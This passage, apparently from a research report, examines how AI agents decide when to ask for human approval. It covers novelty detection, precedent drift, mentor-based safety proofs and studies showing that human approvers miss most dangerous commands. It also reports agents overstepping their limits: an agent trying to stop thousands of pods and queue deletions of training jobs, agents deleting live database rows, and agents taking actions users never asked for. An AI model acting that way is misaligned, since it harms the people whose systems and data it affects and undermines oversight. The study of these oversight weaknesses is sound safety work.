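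### How robots decide when to ask

Robotics researchers have tried to measure novelty without listing features by hand. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained several versions of a robot's control policy on different samples of a person's demonstrations. The versions output nearly the same movement in a familiar situation but different movements in an unfamiliar one, so the variance of their outputs is used to measure novelty.

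The robot also estimates risk, which is roughly the chance that it will fail to complete the task from its current position. It hands control to a human supervisor if either novelty or risk passes a threshold. The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing how often the robot may interrupt. If the supervisor allows interruptions in 1 per cent of time steps, the software sets each threshold at a level that only 1 per cent of past states exceeded. What counts as new therefore depends partly on how much time the supervisor has. If the robot's surroundings change, it may interrupt far more often than the supervisor planned.

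Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots' performance was 80 per cent higher than with the next best method, and the people's was 58 per cent higher.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and assigns a confidence to each. The robot discards the options below a cutoff, then acts if one option remains or asks for help if several do.

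The cutoff comes from practice cases in which people have marked the correct step. For each case, the software subtracts the model's confidence in the correct step from 1. With 400 cases and a target of 90 per cent, it sorts the resulting scores from lowest to highest and takes the 361st, because 401 × 0.9 rounds up to 361. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. It would ask if the model gave the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, but it would act if the figures were 0.9 and 0.05. (KnowNo also adjusts the target slightly so that the result holds for one fixed set of practice cases.)

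The robot should then complete at least 90 per cent of new tasks, if they come from the same distribution as the practice cases and the person answers correctly. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. However, like other formal guarantees based on similarity, its guarantee does not cover tasks that differ from the practice cases. If the model is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar task, it leaves the robot with only one option, so the robot doesn't ask for help.

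*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared ways for a robot arm in a toy kitchen to detect that it needs help. One was a conformal method, set to miss at most 20 per cent of the cases where the robot needed help. On familiar tasks, one version of this method caught 82 per cent of the steps where the robot needed help, but only 32 per cent of its requests for help were necessary. A small model trained on expert labels for each step caught 78 per cent, and 80 per cent of its requests were necessary.

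All the methods did worse when the researchers rearranged the kitchen and added unfamiliar objects. But the trained model transferred surprisingly well to a simulator with different tasks, so it had learned something more general than the layout of one kitchen.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations in language-model agents

An agent that is uncertain about an action may be in an unfamiliar situation, so its uncertainty could trigger a request for human approval. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step distinguished failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60. The agents often changed their line of search, so their early doubts were about one they later abandoned.

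This timing is a problem for an approval gate, which has to stop an action before it happens. Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models because they needed the models' internal probabilities. Stronger closed models might do better.

Other results vary widely between tasks. On simulated airline and retail tasks, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROC scores between 0.205 and 0.523 for two common measures of uncertainty. A score well below 0.5 means that the measure tends to rank cases in the wrong order. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), one measure scored 0.725 on telecom tasks, but only 0.228 when the same step-by-step values were combined differently. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

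Detectors trained to recognise faulty plans have done better. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small model to find plans that were malformed or didn't fit the task. It caught 86 to 92 per cent of the failures in outside test sets. On balanced test sets, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.88 to 0.94, compared with at most 0.69 for standard methods that learn without labelled examples.

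These scores can be misleading if the test cases resemble the training cases. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both, the AUROC of a detector without access to content rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks. Yudkowsky's worry about this resemblance applies even to a small detector. False alarms can also make a detector unusable. Zavrak cites an earlier detector that raised an alarm on 66.7 per cent of harmless data, which at the clinic could mean two needless approval requests for every three harmless tasks.

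An agent can also make errors on a familiar task when what it reads changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models set up to include the correct answer in their list of possible answers 90 per cent of the time. This rate fell to 74 per cent when a model also read unanimous wrong answers from other agents. The question was the same, so checking whether it was new would not have helped.

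Letting the agent decide for itself has not solved the problem either. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) measures both the unnecessary questions an agent asks and the necessary ones it fails to ask, and in April 2026 no model did consistently well on both. Pochampally found that a policy for asking can closely match human judgements while ignoring changes in the situation.

### How the precedent set drifts

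Suppose the clinic has a good measure of distance, and its software treats any action within distance 1 of a precedent as familiar. What the agent can do a year later depends on which actions become precedents.

Suppose a $100 difference between payments counts as one unit of distance, and the largest payment the manager has allowed is $500. The agent pays $590, which is 0.9 units away, so the software doesn't request approval. If every executed action becomes a precedent, a payment of $680 also counts as familiar, because the software now compares it with $590. After thirty steps of this size, the agent is paying $3,200, which is 27 units from the original $500, and the manager has not received a single request.

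If only approved actions become precedents, the $590 payment still runs without approval, but a $680 payment needs approval because it is 1.8 units from $500. Once the manager approves the $680 payment, a $770 payment runs without approval and an $860 payment needs it.

| Which actions become precedents | Requests on the way from $500 to $3,200 |
|---|---|
| Every action that runs | 0 |
| Only actions the manager approves | 15 |
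| None after the original $500 payment | 29 |

Counting only approved actions is a reasonable compromise, because the manager's decisions still widen what the agent can do. But the payments can drift just as far if she judges each request against the last payment she approved. Each request adds only $180, and she may never compare $3,200 with $500. The software could also show her the original precedent, or require a fuller review after a set number of steps.

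Medical devices in the United States have drifted in a similar way, even though a regulator clears each one. Under a procedure known as 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a device because it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the precedents for the DePuy ASR XL hip implant and found 95 different devices. It notes that many devices that serve as precedents under this procedure have never themselves been assessed for safety and effectiveness.

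Metal-on-metal hip implants reached patients without clinical trials. According to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), they often needed repair surgery at a rate at least four times that of traditional hip replacements. Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a device could remain a valid precedent even after its maker had voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA had ordered its removal or a court had found it misbranded or misrepresented. The comparison with AI approval is imperfect because the 510(k) procedure was not intended to evaluate safety, but it suggests that the clinic should be able to withdraw a precedent that turns out badly and review the later approvals that relied on it.

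### New actions and dangerous actions

Suppose the clinic's agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, and 50 of them are new. Two actions are dangerous, one new and one familiar. With a perfect test of novelty, the manager would get 50 requests, 49 of them about harmless actions, and the familiar dangerous action would run without approval.

Familiar operations can do great damage. Engineers stop processes and delete jobs all the time, but an agent in a long session at Anthropic tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Hoque and colleagues give the example of a robot moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth, which requires precision no matter how often the robot has done it.

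An agent could instead decide whether to ask by predicting the consequences. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, built a controller that chooses between asking the user, searching for information, taking a reversible action and taking an irreversible one. It scores each option as

chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error,

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required authorisation, and λ and η set how much the costs and errors count. To train the controller, the researchers copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points and tried the available options, which gave them 3,115 outcomes. The controller improved the agents' overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575, a modest gain.

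A learned estimate of risk is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, so it can't simply replace a test of novelty. Hoque and colleagues' robot hands over control whenever a situation is unfamiliar enough, whatever the estimated risk, and uses the risk estimate to find dangers in familiar situations. At the clinic, a similar rule would send the manager the first order from Harlow because it is new, and the monthly deletion of patient contacts because a mistake could be permanent.

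## Can asking about unfamiliar situations be proved safe?

The longer an agent runs, the lower its risk of causing an irreparable disaster at each step must be. If that risk is 1 in 10,000, the agent's chance of completing 10,000 steps without a disaster is about 37 per cent (0.9999^10,000). Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a risk of about 1 in a million per step. Testing could hardly confirm a rate that low, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three million steps without a disaster. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that an agent which asks for help will be safe.

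Most learning theory doesn't help here because it is about the average error rate. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million has cut its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which counts as learning well by the usual standard. But if any mistake could be fatal, the total number of mistakes matters, and it has risen from 100 to 1,000.

An agent also can't find out what is fatal by trying it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing tells them apart beforehand. An agent on its own can only guess. The proofs therefore give it a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent asks. (A policy is a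 rule that picks an action for each situation.)

### Planning for the worst credible case

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that considers a huge set of world-models. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any series of actions. The agent gives every model a starting probability and updates that probability as evidence comes in.

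A number between 0 and 1, called β (beta), sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step the agent ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them from the top down until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among the models it kept. Suppose the clinic's agent has three models of Harlow Medical:

| Model of Harlow | Probability | Value of paying Harlow in advance | Value of a small order from the second supplier |
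|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Often late | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fraudulent, and ruins the clinic | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the top two models, whose weights add up to 0.97. Paying Harlow is worth at least 0.6 in both, so the agent pays. With β at 0.99, it has to keep the fraud model too, and it orders from the second supplier.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. The agent asks if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive margin. It also asks whenever its best worst-case estimate is zero, which means every plan it has could end as badly as possible.

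Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never becomes the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the starting probability of one particular gloomy model. In this model the world works exactly as it really does until E happens, and then the reward is zero forever.

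The proof relies on the gloomy model and the truth making identical predictions until E happens, so that no earlier evidence can separate them. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the gloomy model, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan, or asks the mentor if it has none. Cohen and Hutter call this respecting precedent.

The result solves the problem of the endless blocklist because nobody has to describe E. The agent's set of models includes a pessimistic version for every event that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory, including disasters that the clinic's manager has never imagined.

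However, the strength of the guarantee depends on w. If w is one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 gives a probability of at least 99 per cent, but a β of 0.999 gives a bound of zero, which guarantees nothing. Designers who can't describe an event can't calculate its w, so they don't know how pessimistic the agent has to be. The protection for an event also ends once the mentor causes it. After the manager sends one patient's records to a hospital, "patient data leaves the clinic" has a precedent, although "patient data goes to a stranger" still doesn't.

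The agent can learn to behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter imagine a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns twice as much. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. The mentor might have made any one of these choices, but someone watching the whole sequence could eventually tell the agent from the mentor.

Nobody can run this agent in a realistic setting, because it would have to update the probability of every world-model in an enormous set and search through every possible policy at each step. Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only when the set of models is very simple, and they offer it as a guide for approximations.

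Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reach a similar guarantee with a simpler agent. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is large. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and could lose a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls to −1 or below. With L at 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting −L forever is enough to make it do so. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

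Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how fast the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which the 2020 paper did not. But L has to double for every extra bit in the shortest program that could recognise the event, so an event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger. Their agent is still not computable. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids some useful results that its mentors couldn't have achieved. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

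### Using the mentor's answer to a similar question

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, uses an approach that doesn't need probabilities for world-models. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x, described by a list of n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(x, y) of an action y is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, as in the calculation that gave 37 per cent. The agent tries to maximize this product.

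The agent never sees the payoffs, because the world shows only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns entirely from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to a new situation. The paper assumes what it calls local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here x is the present situation, x′ is another one, and πᵐ(x) and πᵐ(x′) are the actions the mentor would choose in each. The left side is the difference in safety between taking πᵐ(x) and taking πᵐ(x′) in the present situation. ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations, and L is a constant that limits how quickly the mentor's advice can become unsafe with distance. This L is unrelated to the L in Ebtekar and Cohen's agent. If L is 0.001 and the situations are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer from x′ adds a risk of at most 1 in 100,000.

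Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent describes situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 mm, a description that recorded only the width would make two very different cases look similar, and a better description would show the difference.

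Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that safety cannot be guaranteed in general, even with local generalisation. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections along a line of length 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on roughly 900,000 steps and gets about half of them wrong. The risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess is zero at the edges of a section and 1 in 20,000 in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's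 chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent does much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. Suppose the manager pays new suppliers in advance for any order below some limit, and the agent has to learn the limit. Each answer rules out many limits. If she would pay $600 in advance, the limit must be above $600, so she would also pay $300. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. The class of payment limits has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit allows the larger of two orders and forbids the smaller.

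Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations arrive with some randomness. (If an adversary picks them exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.) As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

### The rule, step by step

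The 2025 version of the method works like this:

1. A learning program proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent finds the closest stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is within a set distance, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. If not, the agent asks the mentor, does what she chooses, and stores the situation with her choice.

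The agent also asks occasional random questions in familiar situations to correct the learning program.

The comparison in step 2 is stricter than an ordinary check for novelty. Suppose the manager chose payment on delivery for a $640 order from an unknown firm. A week later the program proposes payment in advance for a $650 order from another unknown firm. The two orders are similar, but step 2 compares the proposal only with cases where she chose payment in advance. The nearest of those involved a supplier the clinic had used for ten years, so the agent asks her. Because the agent stores only the choices she makes when an unfamiliar case reaches her, payments can't rise gradually from $500 to $3,200 unless she chooses larger amounts herself.

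The method is safe because it limits both the number of mistakes and the harm each one can do. With the figures above, acting within a distance of 0.01 adds a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per mistake. The added risk could reach about 10 per cent if the agent departed from the mentor's choice on all 10,000 steps, but it is at most about 0.1 per cent if the learning program limits these departures to 100 steps.

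The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations, but an agent's actions also affect which situations it meets later. Some earlier definitions of good performance had the same gap, so an agent that had already entered Hell could count as performing perfectly because nothing it did there made any difference. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same situation, let each act on its own, and compare their total rewards. They prove that the agent's average shortfall and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even when some actions are irreversible and nobody ever resets the agent.

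These results concern what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, and the approach can be very slow. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, this gives the following for a million steps:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million steps |
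|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 |
| 10 | about 534,000 |
| 100 | about 934,000 |

These figures show how the bound grows and are not forecasts. But a clinic that describes an order by its price, supplier, delivery date and a few other facts would be in the middle row, where the manager answers about half of all cases. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that starting the agent with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

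### How well the assumptions hold in practice

All of these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the manager had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster with each decision, an agent that matched her perfectly would have only a 37 per cent chance of making 10,000 decisions without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid those uses when no such mentor exists.

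Their proofs also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and that the designers know which class it belongs to. Suppose the manager pays up to $500 in advance, and the deputy who covers for her on Fridays pays up to $1,000. An agent that asks about $700 orders will get different answers on different days, and no single spending limit fits all the answers. The manager might also become stricter after a bad month, or consider how a supplier sounds on the phone, which the agent can't observe. The proven limit on mistakes would not apply in any of these cases.

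The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows how the measurement can go wrong. The researchers used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it.

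The researchers then let the agent ask an expert program for help whenever it was uncertain. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking at random times worked better. Using a detector of unusual observations, applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, to decide when to ask worked only about as well as asking at random.

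For comparison, Trinh and colleagues trained a program on the test levels to decide from the raw image when to ask. It asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The image contained the necessary information, but the agent's internal representation apparently did not include the coin, so a misplaced coin would count as familiar under a distance based on that representation.

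Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested 23 methods of deciding when to ask an expert, in 19 simulated environments that included video games and robot tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. A program trained with access to the test conditions did substantially better in 10 of the 19, which shows that better rules exist. The experts were simulated, so the agents never dealt with a tired or inconsistent person.

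*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking a mentor, since a human supervisor for every deployed system may be impractical. The paper proves that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to learn and should decline every time. The paper's algorithm acts only in a trusted region around what it has learned. These results assume that doing nothing is safe, which wouldn't be true at a clinic about to run out of gloves.

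### Choosing an action and approving one

In these proofs the mentor chooses the action herself, whereas an approver only allows or refuses what the agent has chosen.

A mentor who can be trusted to act safely may still approve a dangerous action proposed by an AI. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that she could be trusted never to take it herself. Ebtekar and Cohen similarly note that their agent's mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas the person overseeing an earlier system had to recognise and block every catastrophic one.

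Suppose there are 1,000 ways for the clinic to buy gloves, and ten of them involve forged sterility certificates that the manager couldn't detect. As a mentor, she would ring the second supplier, as she always has, so the forgeries would never matter. But when she acts as an approver, the agent picks the offer she sees. If forged goods are the cheapest, it may well pick one of the ten, and she will see nothing wrong with it.

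After a manager refuses a proposal, the agent also still chooses what to propose next, whereas a mentor's first answer would settle the matter. Suppose the manager catches 95 per cent of dangerous proposals and the agent makes 20 different ones. If her errors are independent, the chance that she allows at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model can include an approver if the agent's proposal is made part of the situation and the mentor is given two actions, allow and refuse. The theorem would then show that the system is nearly as safe as one in which she reviews every proposal. That guarantee would be useful only if she were almost perfect at judging proposals that an agent had searched for. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real approvers come close to that.

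If the manager had to choose, she would have to find the gloves herself and would lose much of the benefit of an agent that can discover a supplier like Harlow. She also can't choose well when she doesn't know how to do the work. The clinic could have her choose only when a mistake would be permanent, or ask what she would do before showing her the agent's proposal.

A mentor also has to work from the situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their guarantee requires mentors never to cause the bad event, even when they take over after other policies have acted. If the agent has already let the clinic's accounts with its old suppliers lapse, the manager may have no safe order left to choose.

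## Do people stop dangerous actions when they are asked?

The largest experiment so far suggests that people answering ordinary approval requests fall far short of the almost perfect approver the proofs would require. Anthropic published it in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

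Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
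| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If one refusal from either the testers or the reviewer had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers would have added little because they refused only 5 per cent of the commands that the reviewer allowed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked.

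Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, because even early in a session testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Sending people only novel actions would spare them many requests, but fewer requests alone would not have made these testers reliable.

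If the clinic's manager refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests that reached her, instead of 90 per cent, the gate would stop 11 per cent of dangerous novel actions instead of 73 per cent. A wrong approval also enters the precedent set, so the next action of the same kind may run without a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

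The testers had less reason to be careful than real users do, because their own code and data were not at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic sells the reviewer that won the comparison, and its article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't check the company's claim that the danger was clear. The article also doesn't give a false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent.

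The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog the next day that the reviewer was better than constantly asking people, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the commands.

Anthropic also looked at people working on their own projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

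### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, although it acknowledges that most requests are probably harmless.

An approval rate can't show whether people stop dangerous actions. Suppose two people each answer 10,000 requests, two of which are dangerous, and each refuses 300. The first refuses both dangerous requests and 298 harmless ones, while the second refuses only harmless ones. Both have an approval rate of 97 per cent, but the first has a miss rate of zero and the second has a miss rate of 100 per cent. Someone who refused only the two dangerous requests would have an approval rate of 99.98 per cent.

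Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one large medical centre's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden about 44 of the 48. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, therefore reviewed both how often doctors overrode alerts and whether they were right to.

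Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which helps in interpreting the approval rate. Users are evidently willing to refuse the agent when they have an opinion about what it proposes.

Many of the rejected plans, though, were probably bad rather than dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. Sixty-five per cent said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

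Some people also turn permission requests off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and these don't count towards the 97 per cent because they generate no requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

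### Studies of people supervising agents

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action allowed 94 per cent of the required actions and 40 per cent of the excessive ones.

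They also allowed some kinds of excess more often than others. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read their private messages, and 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

These participants refused 60 per cent of the excessive actions, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described every action in plain language, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the requests in it deserved refusal, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones.

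Another group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests each instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the requests for excessive actions. The group was no more careful despite receiving fewer requests, perhaps because people who have told an assistant to ask first feel that being asked protects them. Yan assigned some of this group separately after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. All three groups in the study, including one with an automatic reviewer, reported a high sense of control.

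In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Unsafe requests were common and 12 decisions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the prompt itself was probably part of the problem. A version that showed the agent's earlier actions and what the requested action would lead to cut unsafe approvals to 24 per cent, but raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

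People can be just as poor at noticing when an agent's finished work is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. Participants missed the mistake in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers found 57 per cent of the mistakes and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

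Doctors show a similar weakness. In an experiment cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

People who carefully check the code an AI agent writes may not check its actions as carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running commands or accessing the internet, without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully check most or all of the code an agent writes. Checking the code doesn't reveal everything the agent did, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

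Knowing about the risks also does not seem to be enough to make people review actions closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. People who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The figures are self-reported.

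### Why people miss rare dangers

Research on warnings found much the same behaviour long before AI agents existed, and Hossain and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Few people read or understood the permission screens that Android phones once showed before installing an app, and people tend to accept consent boxes that look like familiar boilerplate. Browser warnings were more encouraging, because their effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

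Hospital doctors override 49 to 96 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87 per cent. Overrides of drug-allergy alerts at two large medical centres rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. Some of these overrides are correct, but each useless alert makes doctors more used to dismissing alerts.

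*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates two possible causes of alert fatigue. A doctor may have too much work to tell useful alerts from useless ones, or may stop responding to an alert after seeing it many times. The distinction matters for an approval gate because each cause needs a different fix. If the clinic's manager has too much to do, the clinic can give her more time or send some requests to a colleague. If she has become used to the request, more time won't help much, and the clinic needs to show it less often or make unusual requests look different.

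Rarity also makes people more likely to miss things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and study it by asking people to search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and varying how often one is present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate fourfold in one artificial baggage-screening task. It affects trained people too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

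Someone who rarely finds anything gets used to answering "nothing there" and answers sooner. Their attention also drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches in which 10 or 50 per cent of the images contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. Unlike an X-ray, an approval request usually has the dangerous part written on the screen. But the manager still has to read it, and after hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to expect a dangerous one.

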